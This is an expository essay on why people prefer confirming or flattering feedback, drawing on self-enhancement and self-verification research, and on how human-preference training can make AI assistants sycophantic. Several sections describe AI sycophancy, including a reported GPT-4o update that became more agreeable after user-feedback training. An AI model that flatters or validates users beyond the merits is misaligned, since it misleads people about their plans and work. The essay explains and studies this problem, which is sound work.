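# Why people prefer feedback that confirms them, and what this predicts for AI assistants trained on human ratings

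## What confirming feedback is, and how ratings train an assistant

Confirming feedback is feedback that agrees with what the recipient already believes about themselves or the world. People tend to like such feedback, believe it and seek it out, and psychologists have long studied why. Companies now train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on human ratings. People judge which answers are better, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. If raters favour answers that confirm or flatter them, the assistant may learn to confirm and flatter its users.

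Suppose a user writes a plan for a business that rents houseplants to offices. The plan is weak because it assumes that a third of the offices in town will sign up within a year and leaves out the cost of replacing plants that die. The user pastes it into an assistant and receives two answers side by side. The candid answer lists both faults. The flattering answer praises the plan as original and well thought out, and credits the user with a real instinct for business. The user then has to mark one answer as better.

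### Three motives behind the choice

Which answer a user rates higher depends partly on what they want from feedback. Psychologists distinguish several motives, all of which concern a person's self-view, which is a belief about their own traits, abilities or worth.

Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself, and be seen, favourably. *Quantifying self-motives* (Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides, 2011) divides it into playing up one's good points and playing down one's bad ones. The flattering answer does both, because it credits the person with a talent and leaves out two mistakes.

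Self-assessment is the motive to learn the truth about oneself, whether welcome or not. A user with this motive picks the candid answer only because the plan is weak, and would have picked the praise if the plan had been good.

Self-verification is the motive to have one's existing self-views confirmed, including negative ones. Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, distinguishes it from two other motives by the kind of self-knowledge people pursue. People pursue favourable self-knowledge for self-enhancement, accurate self-knowledge for self-assessment, and highly certain self-knowledge for self-verification.

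*Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) gives the standard explanation of why someone would want confirmation of a low opinion of themselves. People form their self-views by observing how others treat them. Once a self-view is firm, they rely on it to predict what will happen and decide how to act, so an evaluation that contradicts it is unsettling even when it is pleasant. Gregg and colleagues also mention a social benefit, since dealings with other people go more smoothly when those people know what to expect.

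Gregg and colleagues also list a fourth motive, self-improvement, the desire to become better. In the houseplant case, both self-improvement and self-assessment favor the candid answer, so a single click could not show which motive was behind it.

### Where enhancement and verification part

Self-enhancement and self-verification often lead to the same choice. The table follows Kwang and Swann's reasoning about when they do.

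| | Favourable feedback | Unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive self-view** ("I am good at business") | Enhancement: prefer. Verification: prefer. | Enhancement: avoid. Verification: avoid. |
| **Negative self-view** ("I am bad at business") | Enhancement: prefer. Verification: avoid. | Enhancement: avoid. Verification: prefer. |

Only the bottom row distinguishes the two motives. Self-assessment has no fixed place in the table because its prediction depends on whether the feedback is true.

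Researchers test the predictions in the table by measuring two preferences. Let P be how much more people with positive self-views like favourable feedback than unfavourable feedback, and let N be the same quantity for people with negative self-views. Enhancement predicts that the average of P and N is above zero (a "main effect" of the feedback). Verification predicts that P is larger than N (an "interaction" between feedback and self-view). Both predictions can be true at once. For example, if P were 4 points on some rating scale and N were 1 point, people with negative self-views would still prefer favourable feedback, but less strongly than people with positive self-views, and the data would support both theories. The most striking support for verification would be an N below zero, which would mean that people with negative self-views prefer unfavourable feedback.

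An interaction of this kind does not show why people choose as they do. Someone who believes they are bad at business may pick the critic because the critic seems better informed, which looks more like self-assessment than a wish for confirmation.

Kwang and Swann add two refinements to verification theory. First, the theory concerns how closely feedback matches a person's self-view, so praise can be too strong. A user who thinks they are fairly good at business may find "you are a genius" disconfirming. Second, the self-view has to concern the same thing as the feedback, so general self-esteem is a poor guide to how someone will take a remark about their cost estimates.

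Most people see themselves positively, as Gregg and colleagues point out, so most raters belong in the top row. A preference for praise among raters as a whole could therefore come from either motive, and we could distinguish the two only by looking at raters with negative self-views.

### Confirmation of beliefs about the world

The flattering answer praises the user, and it also does not challenge the estimate that a third of the offices in town will sign up. That estimate is a belief about the world, and a person may want it confirmed for reasons that have little to do with self-esteem.

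Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects, or the hypothesis one is testing. Nickerson's widely used review, *Confirmation Bias* (1998), includes seeking and interpreting evidence in its definition, and the glossary entry *Confirmation bias* from FORRT, a network that promotes open research, adds recall. The seeking part is called selective exposure, which means choosing information that supports one's beliefs over information that challenges them.

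Nickerson describes confirmation bias as usually unwitting. People with the bias think they are weighing the evidence, unlike a barrister who knowingly argues one side of a case. Nickerson also distinguishes a motivated form, in which people defend a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they favour a hypothesis although they have no stake in whether it is true. The unmotivated form matters for ratings because a paid rater with no stake in a houseplant rental business could still prefer an answer that fits their belief that subscription businesses are booming.

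### Flattery and sycophancy

Flattery is praise given for the flatterer's own purposes, whether or not it is accurate. It is a form of ingratiation, which covers anything done to make someone like you, including agreeing with them and doing them favours. A plant wholesaler who calls the user's business plan brilliant in the hope of an order is flattering the user, even if the plan is brilliant.

Flattery and confirmation are different, though they often coincide. If the user privately believes they are hopeless at business, the wholesaler's praise flatters them but contradicts their self-view. A blunt friend who agrees that they are hopeless confirms that view without flattering them.

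Sycophancy, the term AI researchers have settled on, here means an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the facts or the merits warrant. The term is an imperfect fit because the dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe insincere or self-seeking praise of the powerful, usually for some advantage. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) observes that this older sense assumes a human agent with a motive. Nobody can identify a motive from a chatbot's answer, so most recent research, including *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output without assuming intent.

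The definition is broad, and researchers disagree about what it includes. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and separated sycophancy towards a user's positions from sycophancy towards the user as a person, a division close to the one between beliefs about the world and beliefs about oneself. They found 44 papers on open agreement with a user's checkable error and only 12 on open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. How sycophantic a model appears depends on which behaviour is measured. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures giving way to a user's rebuttals on factual questions, but as the least sycophantic on another that measures behaviours such as emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing.

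Praise and agreement can come apart within a single answer, too. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, note that a model may disagree with a user and still praise them excessively, or agree without any praise. Their measure of excess compares the praise in an answer, P, with the praise the situation warrants, W:

excess praise = P − W, or zero if W is larger

W rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. "Great work" on the houseplant plan might be about right for a twelve-year-old and excessive for a banker. Vennemeyer and colleagues concede that where W lies is a value judgment that varies between cultures and settings, and they leave it adjustable.

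*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy differently. The user must give a cue (a stated or implied belief, preference or self-concept), the answer must shift towards it, and the shift must reduce what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving out a correction. Warmth, politeness or sincere agreement alone does not qualify. An answer that acknowledges how much work the user has put in and then lists both faults is therefore not sycophantic under this definition. Gushing praise for a user who has hinted at no opinion of themselves is harder to classify. It would count as excess on Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure, but under Li and colleagues' definition someone would first have to find an implied cue.

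### How ratings become behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps that turn such a model into an assistant.

Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it picks up the form of a reply.

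They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a human rater judged better. With these records they fit a reward model: usually another copy of the language model, adapted to output a single number for any answer. In the common version, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores fixes how often raters should prefer one answer to the other:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

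Equal scores mean that raters choose each answer half the time. A gap of 1 point means they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 points means about 88%. The fitting uses raters' choices but not their reasons, so if they chose flattering answers over candid ones 73% of the time, it would score flattering answers about one point higher, other things being equal.

In the last step, the assistant writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the reinforcement learning in the method's name, usually shortened to RLHF. No human has to read the new answers. The reward model applies whatever patterns it found in the comparisons to plans and essays that no rater saw. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that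 optimising against the reward model's scores can enlarge a bias towards agreement in the ratings.

Two facts limit what one can infer from the ratings alone. First, raters only judged the winning answer better than the alternative on the screen, so it may still be wrong. Second, RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows word prediction. Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and they use AI-generated judgments alongside human ones. Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the proportions of human and AI judgments.

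### Who does the rating

An author-rater judges answers to a prompt they wrote themselves, while an outside rater judges answers to someone else's prompt. Meta used author-raters for its Llama 2 model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), paid annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers using criteria the company supplied.

An outside rater didn't write the houseplant plan, so self-enhancement and self-verification have little influence on how they rate praise of it, although confirmation bias about the office market is still possible. A paid rater who wrote the plan is more like a real user, though perhaps not very much like one, since someone who invents a business plan to fill a quota has no savings at stake. Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes the prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of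 sycophancy. Splitting the two jobs is difficult in a conversation of several turns, because someone has to pick an answer before the conversation can continue, and the natural person to do it is the one who is talking.

Users of a live product have the most at stake, because the plan is their own. Some products show them two answers to choose from, as in the houseplant example. More often, products show a single answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who presses thumbs-up under the flattering answer has never seen the candid one, so the click records that they were satisfied but not which of the two they would prefer.

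Companies can train on these clicks directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. But the update included several changes, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the feedback data.

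### Two measures of effect size

Psychologists report the size of an effect in two main ways. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score is from its group's average. Suppose two school classes sit the same exam, marks in each class have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one class averages 5 points more than the other. Then d is 0.5. If the marks follow a bell curve, about 69% of the stronger class score above the weaker class's average, but many pupils in the weaker class still outscore many in the stronger one.

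The other measure, r, is a correlation and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a café records the temperature and the number of ice creams it sells each day. If every extra degree brought the same number of extra sales, r would be 1. If temperature and sales had no straight-line relation, r would be 0. Hot chocolate sales would presumably fall as the temperature rose, which would make r negative. An r of 0.3 for ice cream would mean that the café tends to sell more on warmer days, with many exceptions. Squaring r gives the share of the day-to-day variation in sales that goes along with temperature, which here is 9%.

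For two groups of equal size, d converts to r by the formula r = d / √(d² + 4), so the gap between the school classes, a d of 0.5, is an r of about 0.24. Kwang and Swann put all the studies in their review on the r scale, where the same result is a smaller number.

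## Which questions people ask about themselves: Sedikides's experiments of 1993

People who want to know something about themselves have to decide how to find out. In the 1970s, the psychologist Yaacov Trope began studying that decision by looking at how people choose among tasks when they could learn more about their ability from some than from others.

A task is informative if it has high diagnosticity, meaning that its result separates people who have the ability from people who lack it. Trope and Brickman (1975), in *Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks*, distinguished diagnosticity from difficulty using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. Suppose you have no idea whether you are good at logic puzzles, so you put the chance at 50%, and you can try one of three puzzles. The success rates below are invented, and the last two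 columns are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

| Puzzle | Good solvers who succeed | Poor solvers who succeed | Chance you are good, if you succeed | Chance you are good, if you fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Medium | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Hard | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Good solvers are eight times as likely as poor ones to solve the hard puzzle, so solving it should raise your estimate of the chance that you are a good solver from 50% to 89%. You would learn very little from the medium puzzle. Trope and Brickman reasoned that if people mainly want to learn about themselves, they should choose an easy or a hard task over a moderately difficult one whenever it is more diagnostic.

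The easy and hard puzzles in the table are equally informative, but they carry different risks. Failing the easy one would reflect very badly on you and solving it would prove little, whereas solving the hard one would be impressive and you could excuse a failure. Someone who wants good news at low risk should therefore choose the hard puzzle, while someone who only wants the truth has no reason to avoid the easy one.

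Trope's later experiments supported the view that people seek the truth about themselves. People preferred the most diagnostic tasks, especially for abilities they were unsure of, whether a task was suited to revealing success or failure. They also worked harder and longer at diagnostic tasks. In *Self-Enhancement* (2008), Sedikides and Gregg, leading advocates of the enhancement motive, accept these findings as evidence that people often want accurate information about themselves.

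The preference may not hold for everyone. In *Self-enhancement, self-assessment, and self-evaluative task choice*, Strube and Roemmele (1985) expected only people who have low self-esteem and habitually protect themselves from bad news to choose the most flattering test of their abilities. They expected everyone else, including people with high self-esteem, to choose the most informative test.

### Searching and vague questions

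Sedikides applied the idea of diagnosticity to questions about character in six experiments. *Mnemic Neglect* (Sedikides, Green and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. Participants saw a list of questions that differed in how much they would reveal, and chose the ones they would ask themselves, in private, to find out whether they truly had a certain personality trait.

For the trait "friendly", one searching question was "would I invite a new neighbour over for dinner?", which friendly and unfriendly people would presumably answer differently. A vague one was "do I go to football games?", and many people of either kind could answer yes to that.

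Some participants considered good traits, such as friendly, and others considered bad ones, such as unfriendly. The traits also varied in how central they were to people's idea of themselves. In later work on memory, Sedikides and colleagues treated kindness and trustworthiness as central, because people rate them as important and as true of themselves. They treated modesty as peripheral.

The questions also had what Sedikides called confirmation value, which is the extent to which they confirm that a person has the trait. "Have I ever helped a stranger?" would have high confirmation value for kindness, since almost anyone can say yes, and saying yes suggests they are kind.

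The three motives make different predictions about where people will direct their searching questions.

| Motive | Where searching questions should go |
|---|---|
| Self-assessment | To good and bad traits alike, and above all to traits the person is unsure about |
| Self-verification | To traits the person is already sure about, good or bad |
| Self-enhancement | To good traits rather than bad ones, at least where the trait matters to the person |

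Participants chose more diagnostic questions about central positive traits than about central negative ones. They were also more likely to confirm that they had the positive traits than the negative ones. Self-enhancement predicts both results. Participants also chose more diagnostic questions about traits they were sure of than about traits they were unsure of, which fits self-verification and is the reverse of what Trope found for abilities. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement had the strongest influence on how people evaluate themselves, followed by self-verification.

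Participants' reluctance to ask themselves searching questions about bad traits is the more surprising half of the result. Most people think they are friendly, and someone confident of that should expect a searching question about unfriendliness to confirm it. Sedikides and colleagues suppose that participants were avoiding a threat to their self-view. They may instead have seen little point in investigating a fault they were sure they did not have.

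In a later experiment, reported in *The Why's the Limit*, Sedikides, Horton and Gregg (2007) asked 44 students to write down reasons why they might or might not have each of three traits, and then to label each reason as confirming or disconfirming the trait. Among students who considered whether they were honest, kind and trustworthy, 73% of the reasons were confirming, compared with 38% among those who considered whether they were dishonest, unkind and untrustworthy. They count this as a replication of the 1993 finding. But it is weak evidence of bias, because the students may have told the truth more often than they lied. The choice of questions in 1993 is harder to explain this way, since being friendly is no reason to investigate one's friendliness more rigorously than one's unfriendliness.

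### What the experiments did not measure

The 1993 article became a standard citation for the view that self-enhancement is stronger than the other self-motives. Sedikides and Gregg (2003) cited it in *Portraits of the Self* when they called enhancement "arguably the pre-eminent" self-motive. Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004) wrote in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation* that enhancement and self-protection are stronger than either assessment or verification. Kwang and Swann complain that prominent reviewers treated the 1993 article alone as having settled the matter. Swann, who proposed self-verification theory, had a stake in the ranking too.

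Their main objection is that five of the six experiments did not measure what participants already thought of themselves. Self-enhancement and self-verification predict different choices only when people have a negative view of themselves, and those five experiments had no way to identify participants who believed, for example, that they were unkind.

Knowing that a trait is central for people in general does not solve this problem. In the 2007 study, 65 students rated 24 adjectives, and the researchers kept honesty, kindness and trustworthiness because the group rated these traits the most positive, important and self-descriptive. A student who privately thought himself dishonest would still have counted as someone for whom "honest" was a central positive trait.

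Sedikides acknowledged the gap himself. Kwang and Swann quote his remark that an adequate test of verification would put people's "preexisting (both positive and negative) self-conceptions" at stake.

One of the six experiments did measure self-views, and there the enhancement effect (the main effect) was r = .50 and the verification effect (the interaction) was r = .46. These effects account for 25% and 21% of the variation, and so small a gap is a weak basis for ranking the two motives. Kwang and Swann call the study "absolutely inconclusive" about which motive is stronger. They then pooled all the suitable studies they could find and concluded that each motive governs different kinds of response.

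This objection seems right about enhancement and verification, but it is weaker against the claim that both outrank self-assessment. People who only wanted the truth would question themselves equally hard about good and bad traits, whatever they thought of themselves, and Sedikides's participants did not.

In *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit*, Hixon and Swann (1993) found that students who were given a chance to reflect on themselves were particularly inclined to accept feedback that matched their self-views, which meant criticism for those with low self-esteem. Sedikides, Horton and Gregg suggest that the kind of reflection matters. Hixon and Swann's students had thought about *what* kind of person they were, which tends to strengthen an existing belief, whereas asking *why* one might or might not have a trait seems to weaken it. In the 2007 experiment, students who wrote down such reasons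 rated themselves at 12.20 out of 15 on the positive traits, against 13.09 for students who had listed uses for household objects. They also rated themselves slightly higher on the negative traits (3.68 against 3.03), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### The case for enhancement after the objection

In their 2008 article, Sedikides and Gregg discuss self-enhancement and its rival motives. They decline to take a position on whether enhancement comes first, although they end by calling it "a cornerstone of human psychology". They also concede that self-assessment often prevails when people have time to think. Kwang and Swann, in their review two years later, nonetheless cite the article for the claim that self-enhancement is "prepotent", meaning stronger than its rivals.

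They instead interpret the evidence for the other motives in a way that is compatible with enhancement. They compare enhancement to hunger. People who eat less now to enjoy a later meal more are still hungry. Similarly, someone may seek out an unwelcome truth in order to improve and so think better of themselves later. On this reading, Trope's participants could have been pursuing a better opinion of themselves over the long term.

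They treat self-verification similarly. A person with a low opinion of themselves may ask for criticism without wanting it. Such a person would love to believe praise but does not think they are entitled to.

The suggestion about verification is easier to test than the one about self-assessment, because it implies that such a person would welcome praise if given good grounds to believe it. With self-assessment, if choosing flattery counts as seeking enhancement now and choosing criticism counts as seeking enhancement later, almost any choice fits the theory. The theory becomes useful only when it specifies in advance when people will tolerate criticism. Sedikides and Gregg partly do this by reporting that people are more interested in critical feedback, and less upset by it, when they think the trait can be changed.

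By 2011, defenders of the ranking had qualified it. Gregg and colleagues, including Sedikides, cite Kwang and Swann and write that the questions people chose in 1993 "predominantly (though not invariably)" pointed to enhancement over verification, and to verification over assessment. They then list conditions that change the order. People prefer accurate feedback before a decision and about traits they can change, but positive feedback after a decision and about traits they cannot change.

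The feedback people prefer also varies between groups. Gregg and colleagues mention a small study of imprisoned adolescent boys, who generally preferred accurate feedback to positive feedback, and positive feedback to confirming feedback. In another study, American and Chinese undergraduates ranked positive feedback first.

Questionnaires by Gregg and colleagues suggest why the dispute has been so hard to settle. Among 426 students, the desire for favourable feedback correlated at .37 with the desire for confirming feedback, but hardly at all (.02) with the desire for accurate feedback. They attribute the first correlation to most people's positive views of themselves, so an experiment on ordinary students will tend to find these two desires together.

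### A prediction about prompts

The dispute is about why people question their good traits harder than their bad ones. A prediction about AI assistants needs only the pattern itself: **users will put searching questions to an assistant about their strengths and softer ones about their weaknesses.**

The user with the plan to rent houseplants to offices might ask, "Which parts of this plan show that I understand the market better than my competitors do?" The assistant would probably answer with a specific strength. The user's only question about weaknesses might be, "Is there anything you would polish?" The assistant could truthfully suggest rewording the second page, and the user would still not learn that they had left out the cost of replacing dead plants.

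If the prediction is right, the bias enters through the question, before the assistant answers. Even if the person who wrote the question rated both answers fairly, the question itself would be unlikely to expose the problem. Researchers could check this by taking real prompts in which people ask about themselves or their work, and having judges who do not know the hypothesis rate how much an honest answer to each would reveal.

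The 1993 experiments differ considerably from chatbot use. Sedikides's participants picked questions from a list to ask themselves, whereas users write their own questions and ask a chatbot, which can bring up things they did not ask about. Users also often bring drafts they can still change, and people tend to prefer accuracy when change is possible. The asymmetry should therefore be weaker when someone asks about a plan they have not yet acted on, and stronger when they ask about a business they have already launched or a talent they believe they were born with.

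## Choosing a critical evaluator: Swann's experiments with people who think poorly of themselves

Most of Sedikides's 1993 experiments did not measure what participants already thought of themselves, so they could not show how people with a low opinion of themselves respond to praise. William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, had been studying such people since the early 1980s. His self-verification theory predicts that they will often prefer a critic to an admirer, and in his best-known experiments they had to choose between the two.

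### Two reasons to want a low opinion confirmed

In *The Saboteur Within* (2021), Ashokkumar and Swann describe the theory's two reasons why people want confirmation. The epistemic reason is that confirmation keeps the world predictable, and the pragmatic reason is that it keeps social interactions smooth.

As an example of the epistemic reason, suppose you have believed for years that you are bad with money, and an accountant tells you that you have a gift for it. If she is right, you have misjudged something you should know better than anyone, and you may wonder what else you have got wrong.

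The pragmatic reason applies too, because the accountant may now want you as treasurer of the tennis club, and you expect to keep the books badly and disappoint her. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) argue in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* that people are more likely to achieve their social goals when others expect neither too much nor too little of them.

Ashokkumar and Swann illustrate the value of a stable self-view with William Thompson, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Years of heavy drinking had damaged Thompson's memory so badly that he forgot who he was. He did not know how to act towards people and could not keep up relationships. The case shows how much a person loses by having no self-view, but it does not show that people will defend an unpleasant one.

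More direct evidence comes from a 2013 study, cited by Ashokkumar and Swann, in which Ayduk and colleagues recorded people's cardiovascular responses to feedback. People with negative self-views reacted to positive feedback as if to a threat, while negative feedback aroused them in a way that psychologists associate with approaching something. People with positive self-views showed the opposite pattern. This fits the epistemic reason, though someone who feared disappointing an admirer might also find praise threatening.

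### From attention to choice

Swann and Read published the founding studies in 1981. In *The Trouble with Change* (1997), Swann recounts that people with negative self-views spent longest examining what someone had written or said about them when they expected it to be unfavourable, and remembered more of the unfavourable statements. People with positive self-views did the reverse. When participants suspected that another person liked them more than they thought they deserved, they tried to lower that person's opinion to match their own.

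But close attention to criticism is weak evidence of wanting it, because a person may study criticism to rebut it. So in later experiments, researchers measured each participant's self-view, then asked whether the participant would rather meet an evaluator with a favourable impression of them or one with an unfavourable impression.

People tended to choose the evaluator whose opinion matched their self-view, so those with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable one. By 1997 Swann had counted more than a dozen replications. They included men and women, and covered self-views about intelligence, sociability and dominance as well as general self-worth. He described them as coming from different laboratories, although he co-wrote four of the five he named as examples.

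Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi (1992) tested whether these participants wanted to meet the critic or were only avoiding an admirer whom they expected to disappoint. Participants could choose to take part in an unrelated experiment instead of meeting either evaluator. Giesler and colleagues report that depressed participants preferred meeting the unfavourable evaluator to doing the other experiment, but preferred the other experiment to meeting the favourable evaluator. So they wanted to meet the critic as well as avoid the admirer.

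### What participants said as they chose

In *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) had participants think aloud into a tape recorder while they chose an evaluator. One participant with low self-esteem said the favourable evaluation "sounds good" but doubted it was correct, and chose the critic, who "seems to know more about me". Another comment was that the critic "better reflects my own view of myself, from experience".

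Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler concluded from these recordings that epistemic reasons best explained why people with negative self-views chose the critic. People with positive self-views seemed to choose the admirer both because they wanted confirmation and because they liked praise.

The remark that the critic "seems to know more about me" could also reflect a preference for the better-informed evaluator, and some psychologists think people choose the critic because he seems more credible. Swann allows that the desire for confirmation can operate unconsciously. If it does, the reasons people give don't fully explain their choices.

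People can choose criticism without enjoying it. Giesler and colleagues describe another experiment from 1992 in which participants received feedback before they could choose any. Those with negative self-views were happy after favourable feedback and upset after unfavourable feedback, but when they could ask for more, they asked for the unfavourable kind.

### The experiment with depressed participants

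Critics objected that these experiments had identified depressed students by questionnaire alone. Such students might be only mildly unhappy, and people with severe depression, who are in more distress, might want praise more. Giesler and colleagues therefore recruited 28 people who met the clinical criteria for major depression in a structured interview, and compared them with 25 people who had low self-esteem but were not depressed and 20 who had high self-esteem.

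Participants filled in questionnaires and heard that two graduate students were each using the answers to write a personality profile. A supposed scheduling error left time to read only one profile, so participants chose based on short summaries. Everyone saw the same two summaries, one describing a happy, confident and well-adjusted person and the other describing someone unhappy, unconfident and uncomfortable around others. After choosing, participants rated how accurate each summary was and how much they wanted to read each full profile, on scales from 1 to 11.

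| Group | Chose the unfavourable profile | Accuracy: favourable / unfavourable | Wish to read: favourable / unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 25% | 9.70 / 2.45 | 9.40 / 8.40 |
| Low self-esteem | 64% | 6.60 / 6.48 | 8.24 / 8.64 |
| Depressed | 82% | 5.67 / 7.89 | 7.93 / 9.86 |

Depressed participants chose the unfavourable summary most often, although the gap between them and the low self-esteem group fell just short of statistical significance. Across the groups, people tended to choose the summary they thought more accurate. On average, the low self-esteem group found the two summaries about equally accurate. All 11 members who thought the unfavourable one more accurate chose it, and 8 of the 11 who thought the favourable one more accurate chose that. Once Giesler and colleagues controlled for perceived accuracy, a person's group no longer predicted how much they wanted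 the unfavourable profile.

In self-verification theory, people find feedback accurate when it confirms how they see themselves, so Giesler and colleagues read this pattern as support for the theory. However, as they acknowledge, the unfavourable summary may have been a better description of the depressed participants, and a person who only wanted the truth could have made the same choice. The depressed participants' general self-esteem was close to that of the low self-esteem group (18.8 against 20.4 on a scale from 0 to 40), but the researchers had recruited them because they were depressed, and the summary described an unhappy person.

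The preference also looks much milder in the last column of the table than in the percentages. People with high self-esteem wanted to read the unfavourable profile almost as much as the favourable one, and even among depressed participants the gap was only about two points. Participants were curious about both profiles, but having to pick one turned modest differences in interest into large differences in choice. Preference data has the same limitation when it records only which answer a rater chose, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

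Depressed participants still had some interest in good news. Before seeing the summaries, participants ranked five of their attributes, such as intellectual ability and social competence, by how much they wanted feedback on each. In the high self-esteem group, 58% put the attribute they considered their best first, compared with 48% of the low self-esteem group and 36% of the depressed group. Depressed participants tended to rank their better attributes above their worse ones, but less consistently than the other groups did.

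### Praise under time pressure

Participants in the 1996 experiment could read the summaries for as long as they liked. In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert had studied what happens when people cannot think an evaluation over. They rushed some participants into choosing an evaluator and had others rehearse a phone number while choosing.

According to Ashokkumar and Swann, participants with negative self-views chose the favourable evaluator when rushed or distracted, just as people with positive self-views did. They chose the critic only when they had time and attention to spare. In his 1997 summary, Swann more cautiously describes them as "less inclined to self-verify" under these conditions. He adds that once the pressure was removed, they switched to evaluators who confirmed their self-views. This reversal is important because it shows the same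 people choosing differently depending on how freely they could think.

Swann and his colleagues explain the results with a two-step account:

1. A person notices whether an evaluation is favourable. This takes little effort, and almost everyone is drawn to a favourable evaluation.
2. The person recalls their view of themselves and checks whether the evaluation matches it. If it does not, praise loses some of its appeal.

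Having to hurry or remember a number interferes with the second step but not the first. Hixon and Swann likewise argue that people must be able to call their self-view to mind before they can choose someone who shares it.

Ashokkumar and Swann find a similar order in child development. Infants prefer approving voices at four and a half months, and a preference for evaluations that confirm one's self-view appears by mid-childhood. The account would predict this order, because babies have no developed self-view to compare an evaluation with. But child development is only an analogy for what happens in an adult's mind over a few seconds.

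Swann also suggests a possible third step, in which people weigh the pros and cons of their options. Someone who thinks poorly of their own work might then choose the admirer after all, for instance because the admirer could offer them a job.

The 1990 experiments are good evidence that preferring a critic takes more thought than preferring an admirer. They don't show whether people do the extra thinking because they want confirmation or because they are judging which evaluator is better informed. Judging how well an evaluator knows you also requires comparing the evaluation with what you believe about yourself, and rehearsing a phone number would interfere with that comparison.

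### Dating, marriage and the risk of rejection

Swann also looked for self-verification outside the laboratory. In *Embracing the Bitter "Truth"*, Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde (1992) found that married people with negative self-views felt more commitment to the marriage if their spouse had a low opinion of them than if the spouse had a high one. People with positive self-views showed the opposite pattern.

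Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon (1994) compared married couples with dating couples. Married people again favoured partners who saw them as they saw themselves. Kwang and Swann point out that even those with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses whose opinion of them was extremely favourable. But people who were dating preferred partners who thought highly of them, regardless of how they saw themselves.

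Kwang and Swann explain the difference by the risk of rejection. A partner can confirm your self-view only while the relationship lasts. A partner who thinks very little of you may leave, and so may one who thinks far too much of you and is then disappointed. Dating couples can separate more easily than married couples, so they have more reason to want partners who think well of them. Ashokkumar and Swann propose that the desire for confirmation takes over as people grow more confident that their partner will stay.

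This explanation is plausible, but studies of existing couples cannot establish it, because dating and married couples differ in more than the risk of rejection. A spouse's low opinion may also have helped cause the low self-view it now confirms. Other research on couples does not clearly favour confirmation. Lackenbauer and colleagues cite some studies that link positively biased views of a partner to happier and longer relationships, and others that link accurate views to healthier ones.

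Criticism and rejection are easier to separate in an experiment. In *Self-esteem moderates preferences for accepting versus rejecting interaction partners*, Rudich, Sedikides and colleagues gave participants positive or negative feedback from an evaluator who accepted or rejected them. People with high self-esteem chose to interact with a rejecting evaluator more often than people with low self-esteem did. People who want to hear about their faults evidently do not also seek out people who reject them.

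The exception for rejection makes the theory harder to test. When people with low self-esteem choose praise, a defender of the theory can always suggest that they feared rejection. Kwang and Swann excluded one study from their review because its negative feedback also conveyed rejection. The exclusion follows from their theory, but the theory makes a clear prediction only when researchers determine the risk of rejection before they see the results.

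Therapy can combine criticism with acceptance. Swann describes a study by Finn and Tonsager (1992), who built warm relationships with patients and then gave them feedback that confirmed their self-views. Some of it was harsh ("you are depressed, thought disordered, angry, obsessional"). Two weeks later these patients had higher self-esteem and were functioning better than a group that received no feedback. Swann suggests that patients benefited from feeling that someone knew their faults and still liked them. But the benefit may have come from the attention instead, since the comparison group received no feedback at all.

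### Fast and slow ratings of an assistant

A chatbot will answer a user's next question whatever the quality of the last one, so there is little risk of rejection, and users with negative self-views have less reason than people who are dating to seek praise as protection against it. The pragmatic reason for wanting confirmation is also weaker, because an assistant that overrates users won't appoint them to positions of responsibility. The epistemic reason remains, because an assistant's praise can still conflict with what a user firmly believes.

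Together with the two-step account, this leads to a prediction: **quick ratings should favour praise from everyone, while considered ratings by users with negative self-views should favour an assistant that agrees with their self-criticism.**

Suppose the person with the houseplant plan writes, "I'm hopeless at business, but here's my plan," and an assistant gives two answers. In one, it tells them they have a real instinct for business. In the other, it agrees that business is not their strength and advises them to find a partner who can handle it. They would probably rate the first answer higher if they only glanced at both, but the second higher if they read both and thought for a minute.

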